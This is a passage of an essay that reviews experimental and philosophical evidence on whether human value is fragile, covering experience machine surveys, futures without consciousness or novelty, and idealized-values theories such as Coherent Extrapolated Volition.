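Weijers tried to make neither option the status quo by asking about a stranger named Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and now has to settle in one of them. Participants had to say which would be best for him, ignoring the effects on his family and on society. About 55% chose the machine.

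Three changes raised acceptance from 16% to 55%. By Weijers's account, rewriting Nozick's description to reduce irrelevant factors added about 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and neutralizing the status quo added another 12. The status quo therefore accounts for less than a third of the increase, although it has had most of the attention. Even its 12 points are uncertain, because in an earlier run of the same comparison, 75 of 124 people chose the machine for Boris when the status quo was neutralized, compared with 45 of 93 when it was not. Those results are compatible with a true effect anywhere from nothing to about 25 points.

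Besides neutralizing the status quo, the change gave readers good reason to expect that Boris would have a poor life outside the machine. They read that nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine, and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones in reality.

Some people refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Guido Löhr (2019) reports in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that researchers have taken such answers as a sign of bias in people without philosophical training. He tested whether philosophers do better and found them only slightly more consistent across versions of the case. Imaginative failures affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did. Some philosophers said they couldn't ignore a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad, although the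 question was about their own well-being.

But refusing to enter the machine while advising a stranger to enter isn't necessarily inconsistent. Someone with children may have a duty to stay, and may know nothing about the stranger's duties. Advising a stranger to enter is good evidence against fragility, because nobody who thought life in the machine almost worthless would recommend it to a person with a decent life outside.

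### When the machine is no more pleasant than reality

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that De Brigard only reversed the status quo bias, since his participants start inside the machine. Rowland also criticizes the Boris case because in it life in the machine is far more enjoyable than life outside. Someone can value reality for its own sake and still think that enough pleasure outweighs it.

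Rowland calls this view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism" and finds support for it in De Brigard's results, where 87% preferred the machine to prison but only 50% preferred it to Monaco. If people trade reality off against pleasure, they should be more willing to leave the machine when life outside is more pleasant. This explains the difference well, but it doesn't explain why as many as half turned down Monaco, which presumably offered plenty of pleasure as well as reality.

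Rowland rewrote the Boris story so that Boris would be exactly as happy in either life, and gave it to 81 people online. More than 90% said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey had no option for saying that the two lives were equally good, which Buscicchi considers a serious flaw. Rowland replies that indifferent people would have split about evenly, and that only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. This reply is limited but convincing, since 73 to 8 is far from an even split.

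Adding a third option doesn't answer Buscicchi's other objection, which he calls the "freebie problem". Even a hedonist should admit some chance of being wrong. If the two lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure, so it makes sense even for someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that reality matters. Rowland's result therefore shows that nearly everyone gives reality some value, but it would be the same if that value were barely above zero.

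Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have a different objection to comparisons between lives that feel identical. They think moral considerations influence these comparisons, because real discoveries help others and illusory ones don't. This is a problem for a study of well-being, but less of one for the fragility thesis, which is about everything that makes a future valuable, not only how well each life goes for the person living it.

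Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, doubts that these answers reflect what people find valuable. He thinks they are calculations about what a person would gain and lose. On this account, people can answer different versions differently without changing their minds about what matters, because each version offers different gains and losses. He also criticizes the earlier experiments for allowing only two answers. Participants couldn't say that they didn't know or that they found the choice difficult, so a hesitant refusal was counted the same way as an immediate, horrified one.

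### What a refusal implies

If Stevenson is right, a refusal tells us only which side of the calculation came out ahead. Suppose real life offers 6 units of pleasure and the machine 9, and no further life is worth 0. Three rules for combining pleasure with reality then lead to the following choices:

| Choice | Pleasure, plus 4 for reality | Pleasure, counted at half in the machine | Pleasure × reality |
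|---|---|---|---|
| Real life with 6, or machine with 9 | 10 against 9: refuse | 6 against 4.5: refuse | 6 against 0: refuse |
| Real life with 6, or machine with 15 | 10 against 15: enter | 6 against 7.5: enter | 6 against 0: refuse |
| Machine with 9, or no further life | 9 against 0: enter | 4.5 against 0: enter | 0 against 0: indifferent |

In the additive column, people refuse the machine whenever the weight they give to reality is greater than the extra pleasure the machine offers. Here the weight is 4 and the extra pleasure is 3. In the last column, which shows the product rule, reality is 1 outside the machine and 0 inside it, so no machine life has any value. All three rules predict Nozick's result, but the machine life has 69% of the value of an equally pleasant real life under the additive rule, 50% under the middle rule, and none under the product rule.

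Researchers can distinguish the product rule from the other two by raising the pleasure the machine offers. To distinguish those two from each other, they also have to vary how pleasant real life is. Under the additive rule, people enter once the machine's pleasure exceeds real life's by more than 4, so the threshold is 10 for someone whose real life offers 6 and 16 for someone whose real life offers 12. Under the middle rule, where the goods interact, the machine has to offer twice the pleasure of real life, so the thresholds are 12 and 24.

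As with the other trades, people may refuse every offer only because more pleasure would add no value. Asking people to choose between the machine and no further life avoids this problem, because a limited amount of pleasure is still better than none.

People who fear death, though, might choose the machine however little they valued it. Others might be indifferent because, like Bramble, they think entering it could amount to dying. Nozick called plugging in a kind of suicide. A better question might be how many years of real life would be worth as much as 40 equally pleasant years in the machine. With the numbers above, the answer would be about 28 under the additive rule, 20 under the middle rule, and none under the product rule.

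### How close anyone has come to these tests

Nobody seems to have run either test properly. No study described here raised the pleasure in steps while keeping the rest of the story fixed, and none let people choose between a machine life and no further life. Rowland's story comes close to the second test, because Boris will not go on living unless he picks one of the two lives. But participants could answer only with the machine or reality, so the threat just forced a choice between them.

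In 1989 Nozick wrote that he was asking whether a life in the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than something terrible. A person can answer no to his question and still think that such a life would be very good.

Comparing the two Boris stories comes closest to testing the effect of more pleasure. About 55% of Weijers's participants chose the machine for Boris when life in it was vastly more enjoyable than reality, compared with 10% of Rowland's when it was exactly as enjoyable. Under a product rule there should be no such difference, because no amount of pleasure adds value inside the machine. The stories also differ in other ways, and one sample was New Zealand students while the other came from an American website. But Rowland's extra reassurances about safety should have made the machine more attractive, not less. So it looks as if roughly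 half of people would trade reality for enough pleasure.

We know less about the 45% who still chose reality for Boris. They may think a life in the machine is worthless, or just that it didn't offer enough pleasure to make up for losing reality.

Differences between individuals also suggest a trade-off. Among the 140 people in Weijers's 2018 survey, those who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more willing to enter the machine. Each step up the depression scale went with about 42% lower odds of staying out. An additive rule predicts this, because people who get little pleasure from real life have more to gain from the machine. A product rule would predict it only if their real lives were worth less than nothing. Weijers warns that he tried many variables without correcting for their number, so this finding may not hold up.

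In 2021, Kelly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant high, like that of heroin, rather than a simulated life. This question is closer to the subject of the fragility thesis because it concerns a whole world. Only 5.3% of participants agreed that this would be a good future that we should desire to achieve.

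That figure is lower than in any of the other studies, but her scenario also removes more. Her pleasure addicts don't even have the illusion of friendship or discovery. The question also combines two judgements: how good this world is, and whether we should aim for it. Someone who thinks it has 40% of the value of the best available world should answer no, because we shouldn't aim for it. Buscicchi suspects that some readers imagined boredom despite the constant high, or were disgusted.

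### Paying for a fact that someone will never learn

Economists have studied the question with a real trade-off and much lower stakes. In Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte's preregistration, *Red or Blue Pill?* (2023), participants make decisions for a man called Alex, who will receive two books about economics. The books contain either handwritten notes to him from their authors or fake notes that no one can tell apart from real ones. Alex prefers the real notes. He will also get a surprise bonus, and participants decide how much of it to give up so that he gets the real notes.

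Participants make twelve choices, ranging from the genuine notes plus $1 versus the fakes to the genuine notes versus the fakes plus $50. The point where they switch shows how much they think the genuine notes are worth to Alex. They do this once for a case where Alex will learn which notes he got and once for a case where he won't. Arrieta and Bolte planned for 1,500 participants and told 1,000 of them how likely Alex thought it was that his notes were genuine.

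*What You Don't Know May Hurt You* was first subtitled *A Revealed Preferences Approach*, and the newer version is subtitled *Preferences Over Mental And External States*. In the newer version, 42% of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of what he believed, 22% treated it as determined by his beliefs alone, and 29% cared about both his beliefs and reality. The average participant valued accurate beliefs.

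To value accuracy is to see belief and fact as complements. Suppose genuine notes are worth a dollars to Alex in themselves, believing that they are genuine is worth b, and being right is worth c:

| | Alex believes they are fake | Alex believes they are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Notes are fake | c | b |
| Notes are genuine | a | a + b + c |

If Alex believes his notes are fake, making them genuine changes his welfare by a − c, because he gains real notes (a) but loses the value of being right (c). If he already believes they are genuine, the change is a + c, because he gains both. The difference is 2c, so the fact and the belief interact whenever accuracy has any value. With a at $3 and c at $1, making the notes genuine is worth $2 to Alex if he believes they are fake and $4 if he believes they are genuine.

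The three values can also be calculated from what participants pay. Participants should give up a + b when Alex will learn the truth, a + c when he won't learn it but is sure the notes are genuine, and a − c when he won't learn it but is sure they are fake. Half the difference between the last two amounts is c. Because participants pay in dollars, this measures the values on a cardinal scale, provided they value each dollar of Alex's bonus equally.

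A product rule is the special case in which a, b and c are equal. If all three are $2, the four cells contain 2, 2, 2 and 6, so Alex gains nothing from genuine notes or from believing in them unless he has both. A positive average value for accuracy is far from enough to show that people follow this rule. People who care only about the facts have b and c at zero, and people who care only about beliefs have a and c at zero. If the classification is accurate, 64% of participants therefore showed no interaction, and the average value of accuracy comes from the remaining 36%. Even those who cared about both may have just added a and b.

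Participants may also have paid for genuine notes because giving Alex a fake felt dishonest, regardless of how it affected his welfare. Another limitation is that a mistake about who wrote a note in a book is much smaller than a mistake about one's whole life. If false beliefs do more harm when more of a person's life depends on them, people who would pay only a few dollars to spare Alex the first mistake might give up almost anything to avoid the second. The experiment could be repeated with larger deceptions, such as a friendship that one side is faking, to test whether the value of being right grows faster than the value of what the belief is about.

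## Intuitions about futures without consciousness or without novelty

Someone in an experience machine has lost contact with reality but still feels a great deal. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes roughly the opposite case, a society with real achievements but no feelings. He calls it "a Disneyland with no children". Its technology is far ahead of ours, and some of its structures are more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but none of its members is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally.

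He thinks competition could produce such a society. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, artificial minds might not be conscious if conscious minds aren't the most effective at earning wages. Artificial minds might also outsource more and more of their thinking, until they are hardly separate individuals. If they replaced humans, Earth would have an advanced civilization but nobody to benefit from it.

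The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about societies of emulated human minds, thinks people reject strange descendants too quickly. He advises people to find out first what those descendants enjoy and take pride in. Bostrom's society has no conscious members, so people could follow this advice there only if pride is possible without feeling.

Bostrom's description removes both consciousness and morally significant welfare. Readers who judge the society worthless may be responding to the loss of welfare, since a society where nothing can go well or badly for anyone is close to worthless by definition.

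### What disappears along with consciousness

Pleasure has to be felt by someone. Friendship, as most people understand it, includes enjoying someone's company, and perhaps knowledge is worth having only if someone appreciates it. If all goods depend on consciousness in this way, then consciousness is a precondition in the sense described earlier. Removing it removes every good, so even a person who simply adds up goods will value the future at zero. To learn whether friendship and knowledge are complements, we need judgments about a future that has one but not the other.

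Suppose the best future contains friendship and discoveries, which matter equally. Here is how much of its value would remain, on four views, if something were missing:

| View | Everyone conscious, no friendship | Nobody conscious | Half the population conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods must be felt, and they add up | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Goods must be felt, and they multiply | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| One conscious observer gives everything its value, and goods add up | 50% | 0% | 100% |
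| Goods keep 60% of their value when nobody feels them, and they add up | 50% | 60% | 80% |

The first two views disagree completely about a future without friendship but agree about Bostrom's society, so we can't use reactions to his case to decide which is right.

### Beauty that nobody sees

Philosophers in the nineteenth century argued about whether anything could have value without observers. Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that nothing is good except in relation to some conscious mind. He thought nobody would consider it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate.

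G. E. Moore wrote in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that he considered it rational to try to produce beauty even if nobody would ever see it. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever will, one as beautiful as they could make it and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist.

Someone could agree with Moore because they think unseen filth is bad, even if they think unseen beauty is worth nothing. The choice also requires no sacrifice, so anyone who suspects that unseen beauty might matter slightly should pick the beautiful world, just as even a hedonist has some reason to pick reality over an equally pleasant machine. It would be more revealing to ask what a person would give up for the beautiful world, such as an hour of somebody's pleasure. Later in the book, Moore conceded that beauty on its own has negligible value compared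 with the consciousness of it. By his *Ethics* (1912), he doubted that anything could be good without some consciousness in it.

Moore had used a similar example to introduce his principle of organic unities. He argued that a beautiful object no one sees has little or no value, and that awareness of something is often worth little too, but that awareness of a beautiful object is worth a great deal. If so, beauty and awareness are complements. Sidgwick could accept all three judgements but say that the value lies entirely in the experience, which the object merely causes. The two explanations differ on whether the same experience would be worth as much if the object weren't there, so the dispute is partly about whether contact with reality matters.

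### Whether a zombie could have a good life

In philosophy, a "zombie" is a being that thinks and acts like a person but feels nothing. Charles Siewert has defended the importance of feeling with a thought experiment about becoming one. *Consciousness Ain't All That* (Levy 2024) discusses Uriah Kriegel's version, in which God offers you a life where you achieve everything you want, on the condition that you never feel anything again. Your thinking would otherwise go on as before.

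Kriegel says he would be indifferent between this fate and being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. This implies that the zombie's life is worth no more to him than no life at all, which a refusal alone would not show. He is slightly tempted to accept for the sake of other people, who could read the great books his zombie would write, but Bostrom's society would have no such readers.

Kriegel also shares the intuition that a life in the experience machine is worth little. Together, his two intuitions give this pattern:

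| | Nothing felt | Everything felt |
|---|---|---|
| Achievements not real | nothing | little |
| Achievements real | nothing | a great deal |

In these judgements, real achievements add nothing to a life without feeling and a lot to a life with it, so no rescaling can make the judgements additive. Levy asks where the extra value comes from if achievement is worth nothing without feeling. Kriegel suggests that experience unlocks value stored in the achievement, but he admits this is hard to make sense of, and Levy finds it mysterious.

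The strength of the complementarity depends on how little a life with feelings but no real achievements is worth. About half of Weijers's participants chose the machine for Boris when it offered vastly more enjoyment, so many people probably think such a life is worth a good deal. If it has 60% of the value of the full life, feeling alone provides most of that value, and reality adds the rest.

Levy focuses mainly on the zombie, which feels nothing. On objective-list theories, a good life includes goods such as friendship, art, self-government and achievement, and he thinks a zombie could have most of these. It could also satisfy its desires, at least those about events in the world. Siewert objects that some of his own desires are for feelings, such as the feel of sun on his cheeks. Levy replies that a life can go well with some desires unmet, such as his own desire to play football for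 Arsenal.

He also doubts that the warmth of friendship has to be conscious. Some people who can't recognize familiar faces still respond to them emotionally, but they can't use the response to identify the person, which suggests that they aren't aware of it. This is some evidence that emotions can be unconscious, but it doesn't show whether a friendship made up entirely of such responses would be worth having.

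The ambiguity of the word "conscious" is a more serious problem for anyone who trusts reactions to Bostrom's case. Gwen Bradford describes a prisoner who wants his children to flourish and can't find out whether they do. She thinks he would be much better off if he were aware that they were flourishing. Levy replies that the prisoner lacks information, which a zombie could also have. Philosophers call this kind of awareness access consciousness, meaning that a being can use the information in thinking and acting. The machines in Bostrom's society could have plenty of it. A reader who imagines them as sleepwalkers, or as looms running in an empty factory, has taken away access consciousness as well as feeling.

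Levy also suggests that the horror of becoming a zombie may be specific to our time. The Greeks of Homer's poems prized glory so highly that they might have accepted God's offer for their own sakes. He claims only that feeling is unlikely to be the sole source of value in a life, not that it is worthless. He writes about individual beings rather than whole futures. But if he is right, a society whose members have friends, plans and achievements can't be one where nobody has a welfare, so Bostrom's two stipulations can't both hold for it.

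### How much feeling matters to people

People seem to base their concern for others largely on those others' capacity to feel. In a 2007 study, Heather Gray and colleagues asked people which of two characters they would find more painful to harm. The answers correlated strongly with how much people thought a character could feel (0.85) and weakly with how well they thought it could plan and act (0.26).

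This doesn't tell us how people treat a being that behaves like a human but feels nothing, partly because people disagree about which beings feel. Experimental philosophers have found that people readily say a humanlike robot has beliefs, but disagree about whether it feels pain. When the robot had a human brain, 9 people agreed that it felt pain, 7 disagreed, and 7 neither agreed nor disagreed.

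In a closer test, Jesse Prinz and a colleague had participants read about a scientist who switched off an android and erased his program without asking. The android looked and acted like a human. In one version he could feel pain, and in the other he could feel emotions. On a scale from 1 (completely permissible) to 7 (forbidden), the average was 3.10 for the android with pain and 3.21 for the one with emotions, so people leaned towards permitting the act even though the android had feelings. But no version had an android that felt nothing, so the experiment can't show how much difference the feelings made.

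A larger survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults, conducted in May 2024, had similar results (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues 2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*). The median member of the public would need to be 67% confident that an AI has subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, and the median researcher 65%. But support for protecting AI systems that do have subjective experience was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Many people, then, treat subjective experience as necessary for moral concern about an AI, but not as enough to justify much concern.

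### Empty worlds and extinct humans

Another approach is to ask how much better a world becomes when it gains a conscious being. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (*Population ethical intuitions*, 2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Ratings averaged 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person, 4.23 for a neutral person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy person.

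The neutral person is as conscious as the happy one, but adding them improved the world only about a fifth as much. This fits the idea that consciousness matters mainly as a precondition for happiness and other goods. However, the world already contained a million conscious people, and the first conscious person might add more value than an additional one.

In a second experiment, the world was either empty or held ten billion neutral people:

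| Person added | Empty world | World of ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | 5.64 | 4.74 |
| Extremely unhappy | 2.38 | 3.14 |

People judged that adding an unhappy person did more harm in an empty world than in a populated one. If they thought it important that somebody exist, the harm should have been smaller in the empty world. Averaging explains both rows, since a lone inhabitant sets the average for the whole world and one person among ten billion barely changes it. In other experiments, Caviola and colleagues found that people care about average welfare as well as total welfare. They studied only happiness and suffering, and note that people may also value knowledge, beauty or complexity, which Bostrom's society has in abundance.

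Studies of human extinction test intuitions about a future with no people, though also with no machines to carry on. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave British participants three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants ranked the outcomes, then said whether the first two or the last two differed more in badness. Of those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, only 23% chose the last two. This rose to 50% when the researchers reminded people about the long-term future, and to 77% when survivors would go on to a future without war, crime or sadness.

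Most people therefore concentrate on the deaths and don't think much about an empty future until someone points it out. When the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, the share who chose the last two outcomes rose from 23% to 47% in Britain and from 19% to 29% in the United States, though the American increase was not quite statistically significant. Among people devoted to preventing existential catastrophe, 24 of 28 chose the last two outcomes without any prompting. Philosophers who write about empty futures may be just as unrepresentative as these specialists.

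How people value a future without consciousness may also depend on why they regret extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two thirds of participants in the United States and 70% in China thought extinction in the next hundred years would be bad. Between 21% and 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad. Popular reasons for calling it bad included the loss of all human progress and concern for future generations. Someone who gives the first reason might see a lot of value in unconscious machines that preserve human science and art and add to them, while someone who gives the second might see none.

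### A survey about unconscious machines

None of these results measures what people think of Bostrom's society. Respondents in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) imagined a future full of artificial minds, but those minds were sentient. They tended to expect that people would use such AIs as research subjects (3.46 on a 1-to-5 scale) and exploit their labour (3.23). The belief that a brilliant civilization without feeling would be worthless rests mainly on philosophers' reports of their own reactions.

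A survey could test intuitions about a future without consciousness by adapting Schubert and colleagues' method. Participants would compare three futures: a flourishing conscious civilization, an unconscious one with the same science, art and cooperation, and a lifeless Earth. If the lifeless Earth counts as zero, participants who see a bigger gap in value between the first two than between the last two value the unconscious civilization less than half as much as the conscious one.

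To find out whether people value a galaxy of unconscious machines at close to zero, researchers could then compare it with smaller and smaller conscious futures. They could ask, for example, whether a single village of contented people, lasting one generation, would be better. Anyone who says yes puts a very low value on the galaxy. Participants should see both futures side by side, because those who read only about the galaxy may judge it by the one thing it lacks, much as Hsee's students judged the dinnerware by its broken pieces.

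Nobody in the story should be killed, either, so in every version the last humans could live long, happy lives and freely choose not to have children. It would be harder to get participants to believe that the machines feel nothing. Most members of the public surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Many participants would presumably suspect that machines with a great literature feel something, so researchers would have to ask what they had imagined. Still, researchers do seem able to ask ordinary people such odd questions. When Caviola and colleagues let participants say that a question about empty and full worlds made no sense or that they didn't know, fewer than 2% did.

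Two more comparisons would distinguish preconditions from complements. If goods must be felt to have value, adding discoveries to the unconscious civilization should not make it any better. Removing friendship from the conscious civilization would then show whether its discoveries lose their value too.

### The best game, played forever

Yudkowsky lists boredom alongside consciousness among the things the future must not lose, but a future without novelty, unlike one without consciousness, can still contain pleasure. *In Praise of Boredom* describes aliens who have found the best video game there is, and who each replay its most thrilling level forever and enjoy it every time. They lose discovery, learning and getting to know someone, since all of these involve something new. Because their pleasure remains, an additive view predicts a large loss but not a total one.

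Yudkowsky counts an activity as novel if it teaches an insight one didn't already have, so a game with slightly different colours is the same game. He also thinks some things should repeat, including low-level processes such as breathing and high-level ones such as learning from evidence, and that people should look for novelty at the levels in between.

It is far from obvious where to draw these lines. Yudkowsky points out that aliens with a stricter sense of boredom might look at one day of one human life and not bother with the rest of us. People differ too. One commenter on the essay wrote that some players have a lot of fun with thousands of rounds of *Mario Kart*, while others need the new *Final Fantasy*.

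Diminishing returns alone could make the replay nearly worthless. Suppose value is the sum of the different experiences in a future, and repeats count for nothing. A million years of the same perfect day would then be worth one day, compared with about 365 million for a million years of different days. If each repeat is instead worth a tenth as much as the first day, the repeated years are worth about a tenth as much as the varied ones. The size of the loss depends on how much repeats are worth, and the story of the aliens doesn't settle that.

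### Tedium for the person living it

Bernard Williams's essay on the tedium of immortality may seem to support Yudkowsky. Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a woman in an opera who has been biologically 42 for about 300 years. Everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she has no reason left to go on.

Mitchell-Yellin's *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021) sets out Williams's argument. Williams distinguishes conditional desires, such as wanting a good meal if one is going to be alive, from categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book, which give a person a reason to stay alive. A future life gives me a reason to go on only if I am still the person living it and it offers some hope of satisfying my categorical desires. Williams thinks no endless life can meet both conditions, because either my desires change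 so much that I am no longer the same person, or my old ones stop motivating me.

Critics reply that some categorical desires might last forever, because people can never fully satisfy them or can enjoy satisfying them again and again. Others say that whether someone would eventually get bored depends on their psychology. Mitchell-Yellin thinks the bigger threat to an endless life is that the world will stop offering the things a person values.

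Williams's argument doesn't apply to a mind that can't get bored. Its desire to play the game never fades, and the game is always there, so its life meets both of his conditions indefinitely. Williams explains why repetition would be terrible for someone like us, but Yudkowsky must also judge that repetition is bad even when the one who repeats is perfectly content. People who imagine the endless game may find it awful only because they picture themselves playing it.

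### Choosing variety

Ordinary choices have the same ambiguity. Suppose someone's favourite song gives them 10 units of enjoyment the first time, 8 the second and 6 the third, while their second favourite gives them 7. To get the most enjoyment from three plays, they should play the favourite twice and the second favourite once. They would be choosing variety without valuing it, since if the favourite gave 10 every time, they would never play anything else.

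Consumer psychologists, including Rebecca Ratner, Barbara Kahn and Daniel Kahneman in a 1999 paper, have studied why people choose variety over the items they like best, such as favourite songs. Unless people enjoy the varied sequence less while it lasts, these choices aren't evidence that they value novelty itself, so researchers have to record enjoyment song by song. Even if people do enjoy it less, they may have chosen it because they wrongly expected to get tired of the favourite, or because they wanted to find out what to play next week. Yudkowsky thinks human boredom evolved because exploring was useful in this way, but he believes people now value novelty for its own sake. Researchers could reduce the benefit of exploring by having people choose from songs they already know well.

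Thought experiments can remove the decline in enjoyment from repetition. In one, a person chooses between a thousand years of the same perfect day, with their memory erased every night so that each repeat feels like the first, and a thousand years of varied but less enjoyable days. If they are indifferent when the varied days are 80% as enjoyable as the perfect one, novelty matters to them modestly. If they would accept varied days only 1% as enjoyable, they think repetition destroys nearly all the value of a day. Some people will object to the memory loss rather than the repetition, so a second version could give the same perfect day to different people, each of whom lives it once. Since nobody in that world repeats or forgets a day, anyone who still thinks it much worse than a varied world must value variety for a reason other than avoiding boredom.

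## Whether such evidence can settle claims about idealized values

Suppose researchers ran the thought experiment about perfect days and found that nearly everyone thinks repetition destroys almost all the value of a life. They would have learned what people think now. But Yudkowsky counts the standards by which people revise their morals as part of human value, so today's opinions don't have the last word. He also writes about whole futures, not single lives. To get from the survey to the fragility thesis, one needs an argument like this:

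1. People judge that a life without some good, such as novelty, is worth almost nothing.
2. They would still judge this after ideal reflection.
3. What holds for one life holds for a whole future.
4. So by people's idealized values, a future without that good is worth almost nothing.

Replacing "almost nothing" with "a good deal" gives an argument against the thesis, but that argument needs more evidence. Yudkowsky says only that more than one possible loss would destroy all value, so two such goods would make him right. A critic has to show that value would survive the loss of nearly any single good. Evidence that people can do without talented spouses, or even forests, is far from enough to show this.

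### What idealization means

People sometimes ask for things only because they are mistaken. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's term, Fred's "volition" is for box B. Yudkowsky hoped that a superintelligent machine could work out humanity's shared volition and act on it. The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

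When a person's desires conflict with their ideals, it matters what they would want if they were more like the person they wish to be. Fred also wants to kill a man called Steve. He says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. Similarly, someone who plays thousands of rounds of one game may wish they were more curious, so their volition might value novelty more than their behaviour suggests.

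Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Results range from ones they would readily agree with to ones they would find incomprehensible. We can learn a fair amount about short extrapolations from surveys. For instance, people who rated a happy life of 30 years about as highly as one of 60 would probably change their answers if someone showed them both lives. Today's questionnaires are little help with much longer extrapolations, such as what friendship would mean to people who had thought for a million years.

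The machine wouldn't have to settle whether value is fragile, either. It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. Yudkowsky thinks that if our distant future selves prized cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. People could agree to prevent a future without friendship even if some think such a future would have 1% of the value of the best one and others think 60%.

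Philosophers have also used idealization to define what is good for a person. A LessWrong essay co-written by the user crazy88 quotes an influential version that Peter Railton published in 1986. Railton holds that a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they had full and vivid information about themselves and their circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. The fully informed self acts as an adviser because its own needs differ from those of the actual self. It already knows when every film starts, for example, but it might advise the actual self to look up the times.

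On this account, a friendless life is worth almost nothing to Fred if a fully informed version of him would advise him to trade it for a gamble with a tiny chance of a complete life and otherwise no life at all. Researchers can only ask the actual Fred, who is not fully informed.

### Whether there is a single informed standpoint

Fred may have no fully informed version of himself to advise him, or he may have more than one. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach to well-being is unworkable, and crazy88 and a co-author summarize four of his objections. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so there would be many fully informed Freds, who might disagree.

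Two more objections assume that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. An adviser would then have to live every life in turn, forget each one before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a hermit's contentment after a life in a large family might be nothing like having felt it, and the process might drive the adviser mad.

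These objections apply directly to the fragility of value, because to find out how much value a life keeps without friends, we have to compare two lives that shape a person differently. Someone who has never had friends may not know what they are missing, and someone who has just lost all their friends may overestimate how bad life is for a person who never had any.

Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser accustomed to perfection might think the actual person would be better off dead. In their Forethought essay on how hard it is to reach a near-best future, Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly suggest that people who got used to a nearly ideal world would raise their standards, but they take this as a reason to think the best futures are further away than they seem. If Sobel is right, some of this rise in standards could be bias. An adviser with inflated standards might judge any life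 with something missing as nearly worthless, so value would look fragile even if goods simply add up.

The LessWrong essay replies by replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea it takes from Bostrom. Many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, would vote and trade with one another. This provides a way to settle disagreements without requiring amnesia. But the essay acknowledges that the worry about inflated standards remains, and that no member of the parliament will have lived every life. A parliament could also reach a verdict that none of its members accepts. If half of them think a friendless life keeps 60% of its value and half think it keeps none, averaging their answers would leave it with 30%, which is a heavy loss but not the near-total loss that the thesis claims.

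In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) examines Connie Rosati's argument that the judgements of our fully informed selves have no authority over us. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her work, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. She thinks the theory identifies people with their present motives, although they may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals can count among their motives.

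A woman might care about truth above all else, while her fully informed self wouldn't mind living in an experience machine. If Rosati is right, she can reasonably ask why she should take that self's advice. In that case, we could predict perfectly what people would think after reflection and still not know what is good for them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises similar doubts in *On the limits of idealized values*. His best guess had been that people should value what an idealized version of them would value. He now thinks this view can't provide an authoritative standard without strong empirical assumptions. One problem he raises is indeterminacy. If equally good ways of reflecting lead the same person to different sets of values, the fragility thesis may be true of some sets and false of others, with nothing to decide between them.

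### If value does not depend on anyone's attitudes

What surveys can show also depends on whether reflection creates values or discovers them. According to a passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, an essay about Sobel's paper, philosophers who define value by idealized responses typically think that those responses make things valuable. Moral realists, as the term is used here, think that things are valuable regardless of how anyone would respond to them. For a realist, survey answers are at most fallible evidence about value, and so are the answers people would give after long reflection.

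In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird, even alien. In that case, widespread agreement that goods multiply, or that they add up, would be only weak evidence for either claim. But a realist who dismisses ordinary people's judgements needs other evidence. Philosophers' reactions to cases are an obvious candidate, but Löhr found them only slightly more consistent than other people's.

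The simplest subjectivists think that one outcome is better than another if and only if they prefer it. On this view, a person's present preferences settle which outcomes are better without any idealization, but only for that person, and people can disagree. Arrieta and Bolte's participants, for example, were split over whether Alex's welfare depended on the facts, on his beliefs or on both. If reflection left such differences in place, there would be no single answer to whether value is fragile.

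### What information changes

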